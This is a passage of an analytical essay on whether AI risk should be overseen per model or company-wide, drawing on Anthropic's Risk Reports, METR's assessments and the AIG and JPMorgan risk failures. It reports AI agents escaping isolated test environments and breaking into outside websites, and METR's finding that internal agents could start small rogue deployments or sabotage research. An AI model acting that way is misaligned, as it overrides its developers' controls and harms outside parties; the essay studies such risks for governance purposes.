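Advocates of enterprise-wide risk management have a good reply to all these proposals: an outside authority mostly learns what the company's own controls have recorded. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Other developers then searched their own systems. Anthropic found that its agents had also escaped a test environment meant to be isolated, and Google and Meta made similar discoveries. If those companies hadn't kept usable logs, they would have told a regulator who asked, honestly but wrongly, that no agents had escaped.

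Public regulators would face the same difficulty. After OpenAI agents got into an Australian government health website, the government called the company's disclosure inadequate and announced a new regulator for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the requirements developers would face, including security controls, published safety frameworks and rapid incident reports, but a company can't report an intrusion that its monitoring has missed. Insurers have a similar need, and Trout, Koyejo and colleagues advise them to ask about a customer's governance and audits before selling a policy.

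Outsiders don't depend entirely on the company to learn about incidents. Reuters counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that became public within two months, some of them through independent researchers or the Australian prime minister. But victims and researchers are much less likely to notice a model tampering with safety research inside the company than a break-in at a website, because the only evidence of the tampering may be a log that nobody has read.

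This reply shows that outside authority needs good internal controls, but not that internal controls are enough. The shareholders in the hypothetical would have the same reason to refuse the $2 billion precaution even if their risk officer had measured the danger perfectly. An authority could also require the records it needs and send people to read them. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. This would let them look for what the company's own reports leave out, but they would still need someone with the power to act on what they found.

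## Does the danger lie in single models or in everything a developer does?

A release review examines what a model might do once customers have it. But some harm could happen earlier, while only employees have the model, or later, after the review has ended. In a January 2025 article listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that testing before release is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. Supporters of product-level oversight can reply that nearly every such danger still involves a particular model, so the company could check that model earlier and more often, though this reply works better for some dangers than for others.

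### Dangers outside a release review

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring. A test of how well those safeguards block dangerous requests is therefore a poor guide to the harm a stolen copy could do. The company's network security and staff vetting guard against theft, and they protect every model it stores. The thief may also be an insider, and for the most capable systems, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around.

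Safeguards can also fail in ways that a release review doesn't cover. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed that the filters had been off for contractors' chats until April 2026, affecting 133 million conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during those eleven months. More rigorous testing of either model would probably not have exposed the fault, which lay in how the company ran its filters.

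Company-wide reporting didn't expose it quickly either. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and disclosed the gap only in its second. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, points out that the company then worsened its earlier rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Company-wide reporting helps only if somebody checks that each safeguard is switched on.

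Models can also affect one another. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagined two models that are each safe alone and dangerous together, but more ordinary pairs can also cause problems. If one model writes training data for the next, grades its tests or reviews its code, a fault in the first can spread to the second or hide the second's own faults. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. Anthropic's policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

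### Six weeks of internal use

Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A review timed to the announcement would have come after those weeks of use. Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), use this case as their example of the risks of internal use.

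The guide sets out one kind of report on the internal use of AI models that would satisfy California and New York law as well as the EU's code. A developer would usually need to report only on its most capable or riskiest internal model. The developer would send most of its evidence on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because publishing it could help an insider.

Under the proposal, a more capable or riskier model still triggers each report, which must argue that the model is safe to use. A supporter of product-level oversight could accept all of this and just move the safety review to the day before employees get access. OpenAI has added a review at that point, and Anthropic's August Risk Report describes one at Anthropic.

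An earlier review would still miss the new uses employees keep finding for a model after they get it. Suppose a model answers engineers' questions in March and by May is running experiments overnight with access to the company's code. A mistake by the model could now do far more damage. But if its weights are unchanged, a rule that covers only new models would not require another review, so someone has to keep track of what the company lets its models do.

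### From thresholds to Risk Reports

Anthropic used to organise its policy around thresholds that staff checked for each model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model reached the next threshold before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

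By early 2026, capability thresholds for individual models had become hard to apply. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and more subjective. On February 10, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Two weeks later, it rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy and introduced Risk Reports, which cover many models at once.

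The newest version of the policy appears to be 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. It requires three kinds of publication.

| Publication | When it is due | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report | Every three to six months | All publicly deployed models, plus internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in an earlier Risk Report |
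| Extra analysis of a public model | When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose main risks it has publicly analysed | The new model |
| Extra analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than all those it has publicly analysed | The internal model |

Anthropic's Risk Report must cover any internal model that the company is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Each report describes the company's models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. For every model it covers, Anthropic must present the evidence on the model's abilities and behaviour and describe the safeguards. Anthropic must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the company began using a risky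 internal model between reports, it must consider in the next report whether that decision still seems reasonable.

The rules leave some gaps for internal models. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which could be some time after employees begin using the model. If employees used a model for six weeks before its announcement and the determination took more than twelve days, the deadline would fall after the announcement. An internal model that is skilled at cyberattacks is also out of scope unless it raises concerns about misalignment or automated research. Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which made it such a good example for Maheshwari and colleagues, would not have brought it into scope by themselves. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threats.

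### When outsiders must review a Risk Report

Anthropic has to obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic says it will "work toward" outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's management, can also demand a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi.

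When the policy requires a review, the reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold by law or to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and can't stop reviewers from publishing criticism, though they can't disclose confidential details. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals can't have family or romantic ties to anyone there.

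Outsiders have reviewed more than the policy requires. METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section on October 20 and its review of the section on automated research on November 5. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) describes the first review in a heading as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low. The reviews came about ten and twelve weeks after the report, and Anthropic had finished training two more internal models by the time of the second.

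### What Anthropic gave up

The rewrite also removed the promise to pause. Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while less careful developers continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

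The second reason is that thresholds can discourage honest reporting. GovAI explains that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to admit it. A company might report more honestly without an automatic penalty, because it could call a risk high and still carry on.

Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for breaking promises that people had relied on, arguing that this makes it harder to trust any developer's future promises. It still credits the company for announcing the change in advance. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode adds that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

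Williams and Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, were at first rather negative but became more positive. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and the old policy had an escape clause that applied if rivals lacked similar safeguards. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They suggest that Anthropic could have made other firm promises with little downside, such as requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

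Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a model above the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match their protections or delay. Otherwise, Anthropic sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026, its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) recorded one goal as complete, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method that finds ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty.

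The critics are right that Anthropic gave up something valuable when it weakened its promises, but it could have adopted Risk Reports without doing so. In the same document, Anthropic also switched from assessing single models to assessing all its models together. A developer could estimate that combined risk every three months and still promise to stop above a fixed limit. Competition would make that promise hard to keep, as it did with the promise about single models.

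### METR's assessment of four companies

Self-assessment is a weak basis for a company-wide view of risk, and METR has tried to provide an outside assessment. METR (2025) proposed assessing each developer "as an entity" rather than focusing on one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first assessment, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. METR designed it to be repeated periodically, regardless of upcoming model releases.

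All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each also provided private information about those models' abilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its progress was changing. METR also drew on its own tests, published research, and a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company before writing the public one.

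METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that the companies' internal AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined what harmful actions the agents could take (means), whether they might attempt them (motive), and whether safeguards would stop them (opportunity). It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

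No one could have reached this conclusion by testing one finished model, because the same model is more dangerous in a company that gives it wide access and rarely reads its logs than in one that restricts its access and monitors what it does.

METR is unusually frank about the limits of the exercise. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so a fifth company might have joined and left without the public knowing. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve the public report.

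Some of the restraint came from METR, which needs good relations with the companies to do this work. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An investor or regulator would learn little from the result about which of the four had the weakest controls. METR stands by its conclusions but says the exercise was not meant to provide "robust accountability".

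### The three questions in METR's proposal

METR has since proposed a standard way to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. METR would have developers work with it to produce and publish evidence on three questions:

- **Alignment:** What do the developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and could its training be hiding signs of worse misalignment?
- **Control:** Could the developer's internal agents do serious harm without anyone catching them?
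- **AI research:** How much is automation speeding up the growth of the developer's AI capabilities?

The first question is the closest to an ordinary model test, but METR also wants to see the incident records and training methods to answer it. The answer to the second depends on the company's monitoring, and the third is about how the company's whole research effort is changing over time.

METR tried to answer the third question at Anthropic. From mid-August to late October 2026, four of its researchers studied the company's internal data and interviewed employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*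 METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, so human researchers were still in control.

Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, accounted for much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The internal models made that argument untenable. I would give this evidence the most weight in this disagreement, because careful reviews of every released model could still have missed the trend.

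The size of the speed-up is less certain than its direction. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but that figure comes from interviews and informal polls. OpenAI's study, released later in November with richer data, found only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure. Both results may be right, since they concern different companies.

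### A threshold for the whole company

Anthropic's threshold for automated research also depends on the pace of the whole company. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

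METR's estimate of 1.9 is close enough to 2 for people to disagree about whether Anthropic has reached this point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it appears to have done so. In an updated share filing, Anthropic told investors that it had not identified any current model as crossing the threshold but might reach it soon, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised such acceleration immediately. Crossing the threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review, and Anthropic decides when a model has crossed it.

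### Models that stay inside the company

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had proved hard to control in internal tests, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

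If a developer keeps a model inside the company, criminals can't use it through a public account, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. If the main danger is misuse by customers, a release gate that keeps the model inside prevents it.

A developer that withholds a model from release may still use it to build its successor. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its August Risk Report covers Model 2, which it has no plans to release, so a review tied to release would never examine that model. Outsiders would also have fewer chances to discover its faults. A pause on releases therefore reduces one kind of risk but leaves the risks of internal use largely unchanged, unless the company restricts that use too.

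### Do company reports blur the evidence?

Supporters of product-level oversight fairly complain that a report covering many models can make it harder to tell which model each result describes than a system card does. Anthropic's August Risk Report is 186 pages long, and its long chapter on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2. The section on all other models is about a page. The policy requires Anthropic to assess each model in scope but lets it group similar models if it justifies doing so.

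METR's reviews give the complaint some support. METR (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" in the sabotage report, which covered only Opus 4.6. It was much harsher about the automated-research section of the first company-wide Risk Report, which it did not think adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the section relied on an employee survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse (METR, 2026). Much of the other evidence was not public.

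However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covering many models. The two documents dealt with different dangers, and measuring how much AI speeds up a company's research is harder than describing one model's behaviour in tests. A separate report on each model would not have improved the survey, because employees use several models over the same months, alongside new hires and more computing power. A developer could not cleanly attribute the resulting progress to one model in a system card.

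Anthropic could reduce the blurring by giving each model in scope a short annex of test results, safeguards and permitted internal uses, so that readers could trace a company-wide rating back to particular models. METR already studies both individual models and the company as a whole. In September 2026 it published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release, while its researchers were inside Anthropic measuring the speed of the company's research.

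## What happened when one unit of a financial company carried most of its risk

A company-wide report can expose the worst danger, but it can just as easily hide it in a total. Finance is the best place to find out which happens in practice, because large banks and insurers have had central risk officers and numerical limits for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their failures in detail.

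### Five units with the same expected loss

Suppose a financial company has $5 billion of capital. Four of its units each have a 10% chance per year of losing $100 million. A fifth has a 0.1% chance per year of losing $10 billion. Each unit's expected loss is $10 million a year, so a risk officer who used expected loss to compare them would rank them equally.

Banks often use a different measure, value-at-risk (VaR), which they usually calculate for a single day. Calculated for a year, a 99% VaR is the smallest amount that the loss will not exceed in at least 99% of years. Each of the four ordinary units has a VaR of $100 million, because it loses that much in more than one year out of a hundred. The fifth unit has a VaR of zero, because it loses nothing in 99.9% of years.

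| | Each ordinary unit | Fifth unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a year | 10% | 0.1% |
| Size of the loss | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| 99% VaR | $100 million | Zero |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Loss as a share of the company's capital | 2% | 200% |

The company-wide VaR doesn't reflect the fifth unit's risk either. If the losses are independent, two or more of the ordinary units lose money in about 5% of years, and three or more in about 0.4%. The whole company therefore has a 99% VaR of $200 million, and would have the same VaR if it sold the fifth unit. Directors could receive an accurate company-wide figure every quarter and never learn that one unit could ruin the company.

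A stricter cut-off would expose the problem, but suddenly. At 99.95%, the company's VaR jumps from $200 million to $10 billion. The risk officer could also calculate the average loss in the worst 1% of years, a measure called expected shortfall. By that measure, the fifth unit looks ten times as dangerous as any other. Or she could ignore the probabilities and ask what is the most each unit could lose. These methods work only if she knows that a $10 billion loss is possible. At AIG, the chief risk officer didn't know how his company's riskiest contracts worked.

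### AIG Financial Products

American International Group (AIG) was the world's largest insurance company by assets. One of its subsidiaries, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps. The seller of such a swap collects a regular fee and, like an insurer, promises to pay the buyer if a particular bond or loan defaults. The subsidiary's swaps grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $533 billion in 2007, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011). *Wall Street's Golden Goose* summarises the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the 2008 crisis.

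The swaps that did the damage covered $79 billion of securities backed mostly by subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit. Banks had bundled the loans and divided each bundle into layers. When borrowers defaulted, the bottom layer lost money first. AIG insured the top layers, which would lose money only if defaults were extraordinarily high.

Robert Lewis became AIG's first chief risk officer in 2004 and set up its Enterprise Risk Management department. He told the inquiry that the subsidiary relied on a model by a leading finance professor that assumed economic conditions as bad as any since the Second World War (Lewis, 2010, *Testimony of Robert E. Lewis*). The model showed, with 99.85% confidence, that the layers AIG had insured would suffer no credit losses.

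AIG's models estimated the risk of default, but AIG could owe money long before anyone defaulted. Most of the contracts required it to hand over collateral, meaning cash or securities held as a guarantee, if the market value of the insured securities fell far enough. A downgrade of AIG's own debt could have the same effect. In late July 2007, Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral. AIG replied that its models predicted no defaults, but Goldman's executives considered this irrelevant because the contracts depended on market value.

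AIG's chief executive, chief financial officer, chief risk officer and chief credit officer told investigators they hadn't known about these terms until the demands arrived, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007*, a chapter of its final report. Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, did know, as did its chief swap salesman, who thought the terms were standard. The Office of Thrift Supervision, AIG's federal supervisor, didn't know either, although it had spent nearly three months examining the subsidiary's risk management for its *Targeted Review* (2007) and had finished on July 13, about two weeks before Goldman's demand.

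The inquiry concluded that AIG had sold the swaps without putting up initial collateral, setting aside capital or hedging (Insurance Journal, 2011). By mid-August 2008 it had handed over $16.5 billion in collateral. Rating agencies downgraded it on September 15, which triggered further demands for collateral, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion in return for a stake of about 80%. The government's commitments eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). The amount paid out peaked at $141.8 billion in April 2009. AIG later repaid the Federal Reserve, and the assistance ended in 2013.

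### Who failed at AIG

The first failure was in Cassano's subsidiary, which took on the exposure and misjudged it. But the central risk function had a chance to catch the mistake. Lewis testified that his department became worried about the housing market in late 2005. In early 2006, AIG's chief credit officer raised this with Cassano, who replied that his own staff shared the concern and that he had decided to stop. With one exception, the subsidiary stopped selling new swaps on subprime mortgages, but it kept the old ones because everyone judged them safe.

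This was a fairly good result for enterprise risk management, because the central staff noticed the right danger more than eighteen months before the first demand for collateral, and the subsidiary acted on it. But apparently nobody at the centre read the existing contracts closely enough to find out what would happen if prices fell. Lewis had little authority to insist, because neither Cassano nor the subsidiary's risk staff reported to him, and AIG's policy was that business units were responsible for risk.

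Cassano's account is less flattering to headquarters. Life Insurance International reports that he told the inquiry a credit risk committee at AIG, which included the chief financial officer and the head of enterprise risk, had approved every swap above $250 million. Martin Sullivan, AIG's former chief executive, testified that he learned of the swap portfolio only in 2007 and that the reports he received "didn't indicate any problems", according to City A.M.'s *AIG's Sullivan says risks were not clear*. Both men had reputations to protect, but their accounts could both be true, because a committee can approve many large deals one at a time without anyone telling the chief executive what they add up to.

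If Cassano is right, staff at headquarters saw the contracts and still missed the collateral terms, which would be worse than never seeing them. On either account, most of the blame at headquarters falls on the central risk function and on the executives who gave it so little power. There is less public evidence about what individual directors knew, but they oversaw an arrangement in which the people checking AIG's most dangerous unit worked for its head. The inquiry called the affair a "profound failure in corporate governance".

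AIG had a second large bet on mortgages. Its insurance subsidiaries lent out securities in exchange for cash and invested much of it. By the end of 2007, AIG had lent $75 billion of securities and had put 65% of the cash into mortgage-backed investments. It lost at least $21 billion on this business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission quotes a list of six concerns about AIG from August 2008, and securities lending comes first, ahead of the swaps.

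This strengthens the case for looking at the whole company. Cassano's staff could have analysed all their swaps correctly and still not have known that another part of AIG would need cash at the same time and for the same reason, because knowing that required a view of both businesses.

### Goldman Sachs got out earlier

Goldman's handling of mortgages shows that a central function with current information and authority can respond quickly to a risk. In December 2006, after a run of daily losses on the mortgage desk, analysts sent the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer a report on the major risk in the business. The next day, executives decided to cut the bank's exposure. The sales team soon had orders to sell positions even at a loss.

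Goldman still lost money on residential mortgages during the crisis, but it avoided AIG's fate. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Goldman got rid of the risk partly by packaging mortgage securities into new products and selling them to customers. A good risk function protects the company that pays for it, and in this case others took some of the losses.

### JPMorgan and the London Whale

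AIG's executives could say that nobody told them. JPMorgan Chase's couldn't, because the bank's alarms went off repeatedly in early 2012.

JPMorgan was the largest American bank, with about $2.4 trillion in assets. Its Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. Within that office, traders in London ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives that was supposed to protect the bank in a downturn. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) traces the portfolio's growth from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and then to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. Rival traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion.

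In January 2012, the portfolio pushed the entire bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. An enterprise-wide measure had therefore detected the risk from one small team in a very large bank, as advocates of such measures want. JPMorgan responded by temporarily raising the limit to $140 million, with the approval of its chief executive, Jamie Dimon. At the end of the month, it gave the investment office a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported risk by about half overnight, even though the traders hadn't reduced their positions.

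JPMorgan's own inquiry later found an error in one of the spreadsheets behind the new model. When measuring how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which made every change look half as large. The bank's central model reviewers had approved the model anyway. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May.

Another measure, designed to estimate larger losses over a full year, showed by early March that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion, within 2% of the eventual loss. A senior risk manager in the investment office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April. Few of them led anyone to reduce the positions.

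The unit deserves much of the blame, since its traders also misstated the value of their positions to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. But central risk management also failed, in a different way from AIG's. JPMorgan's risk managers had the numbers, but they accepted higher limits and a more convenient model when they should have demanded smaller positions. JPMorgan's inquiry also found that the limits applied to the investment office as a whole, with none specific to the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, so this fast-growing portfolio shared limits with hundreds of billions of dollars of much more conservative investments.

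JPMorgan's board found in a 2013 review that its risk committee had not learned of the portfolio's growth, or of concerns about it, until newspapers reported on the trades in April 2012. Even then, Dimon publicly called the matter a "tempest in a teapot". The Securities and Exchange Commission later faulted senior managers for not promptly telling the board's audit committee about problems with the traders' valuations. It's hard to blame directors for ignoring warnings they never received, though they could have asked to be told of any breach of the bank-wide limit.

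JPMorgan survived easily, with a profit of more than $21 billion that year, while AIG would have collapsed without government help. JPMorgan's controls failed about as badly as AIG's, and the outcomes differed mostly because AIG's exposure was larger relative to the size of the company.

### Do stronger risk functions reduce losses?

Two disasters can't establish whether central risk management usually works, because nobody holds an inquiry into a bank that avoided a loss. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared many banks instead. They collected information by hand on how the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies organised risk management. (A bank holding company is the parent company that owns one or more banks.)

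The Risk Management Index gives a bank a higher score if it has a chief risk officer, if that officer is a senior executive whose pay is high compared with the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee is experienced and meets often. The index therefore measures the standing of the people who control risk, not the quality of their models.

Banks with a high score in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the final version of the study, which covers 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year. Banks with strong risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better share returns during it.

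This is the best evidence in favour of enterprise-wide risk management in finance, but the correlation may not be causal. Cautious banks may hire powerful risk officers and also avoid risky loans, without the officers causing the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. They also controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and used statistical methods to allow for past risk affecting present controls. They still couldn't rule out every other explanation. For example, a new, more careful chief executive may promote the risk officer and shrink the trading desk in the same year, which would make it look as if the promotion had reduced the bank's risk.

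The study's "tail risk" also covers milder losses than the term suggests. It is based on how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days each year, or about thirteen days. A strong risk function might well reduce those falls and still miss the danger in a unit like the fifth one in the example, which loses nothing in 999 years out of 1,000.

Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, however, found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that large American banks increased their use of new and risky derivatives after they appointed chief risk officers. One of their explanations is that other managers police themselves less once somebody else is responsible for risk. The two studies can be partly reconciled, because a company can appoint a risk officer without giving that officer much power. AIG had appointed Lewis three years before Goldman's first demand. A later dissertation,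 *Modeling the Relation of Bank Governance and Risk Management*, replicates earlier work and tests a wider set of variables to build a better index, so researchers haven't settled which features of a risk function matter most.

### The American rules on bank risk committees

After the crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to make large banks set up risk committees. The Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) applies to companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Each company's board must have an independent committee whose only job is to oversee risk management across the company's global operations. An independent director must chair the committee, which must meet at least quarterly and keep full records of its decisions.

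The company must also have a chief risk officer, who reports directly to the committee and the chief executive. The officer oversees risk limits for the whole enterprise and must tell the committee about emerging risks and weaknesses in risk management. The company can't pay the officer in a way that would discourage an objective assessment.

These rules address some of what went wrong. A chief risk officer who reported directly to the committee could have told JPMorgan's directors about the January breaches without going through Dimon. But JPMorgan already had a chief risk officer and a board risk committee in 2012, and a company could comply with the rules and still resemble AIG. The rule requires an independent risk function but doesn't explicitly require a business unit's own risk staff to answer to the chief risk officer. It also doesn't require a separate limit for each unit that could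 cause the company to fail.

Standards from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, come closer to addressing the problem. They assign duties to three lines of defense and require a bank to manage concentrations of risk, for example by capping its total exposure (Mondaq, *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*).

Regulators have been narrowing the reach of such rules. The Federal Reserve used to require a risk committee at listed companies with as little as $10 billion in assets. Its *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) raised that threshold to $50 billion and divided companies with $100 billion or more into four categories, with the strictest rules for the banks whose failure would do the most damage. The $50 billion threshold was still in force in July 2026,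 but in October the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, announced plans to update fixed thresholds for inflation and economic growth (Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026)). The Federal Reserve was still working on that proposal on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

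The OCC went further in December 2025, when it proposed raising the threshold for its standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks they cover from 38 to 8 (KPMG, *OCC Heightened Standards*, 2026). The OCC had not announced a final rule by early December 2026. It argues that the change would reduce regulatory burden (OCC, 2025). It would keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank with unusually complex or risky operations.

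Another change is already final. Since August 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can formally criticise a bank only if it has broken a banking law or done something imprudent that has materially harmed its finances or could do so (Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*). *Feds Revamp Bank Ratings To Focus On 'Material' Risks* (Hill, 2026) reports that on December 4 regulators also finished changing their bank rating system, the latest of several steps to give nonfinancial matters less weight. Supporters think examiners had spent too much time on paperwork, which is close to Power's complaint about risk management in general. The danger is that a weak risk function may look like a paperwork problem until losses appear. An examiner who visited AIG in 2005, for example, would have found a profitable subsidiary with no losses on its swaps.

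### Where AI developers differ from banks

AIG and JPMorgan failed to oversee the risk concentrated in one unit even though they had better data than AI developers have. AIG's modellers had decades of data about recessions and defaults. JPMorgan could recalculate the value of its portfolio every day from market prices, and one of its risk measures predicted the loss almost exactly. An AI developer estimating how likely its internal agents are to sabotage a research project has no comparable history or market prices to use.

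When risks have market prices, outsiders also have a reason to check them. Goldman discovered AIG's problem because it stood to lose money if AIG couldn't pay, and it sent AIG an invoice more than a year before the rescue. JPMorgan's trading partners disputed its London traders' valuations, which helped expose the false figures. An AI developer that underestimates a model's danger has no trading partners who would quickly demand payment as a result.

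A frontier developer's exposure is also harder to separate from the rest of the company. AIG could in principle have closed Financial Products and gone on selling life insurance. A frontier developer earns nearly all its money from one family of models, and its staff use the same models to build the next ones. It can't sell the business that carries the risk, because that business is most of the company. Diversification, which is much of the reason for taking a portfolio view in finance, therefore offers a developer very little.

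Some of the lessons don't depend on prices, however. A developer can set a separate limit for one dangerous activity, such as the number of agents that may run experiments without a person reviewing their work, instead of relying on an overall rating for the company. It can require a risk officer's consent before anyone raises that limit or changes the test behind it, and tell the board about any such change. The risk officer can also read the terms, which nobody at AIG's headquarters seems to have done. At a developer, these would include the exact permissions each internal agent has and what the agent could do with them if its monitoring failed.

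## What courts expect of a board when one product can ruin the company

When a board overlooks a danger like AIG's swaps, shareholders can sue the directors. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held that directors must make a good faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention, and must respond to the warnings it produces. Lawyers call this the oversight duty, or the Caremark duty after the case that introduced it. Since 2019, courts have applied it in suits against the directors of an ice cream maker, a drug company and an aircraft manufacturer, each of which depended heavily on one product.

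### Two ways to breach the duty

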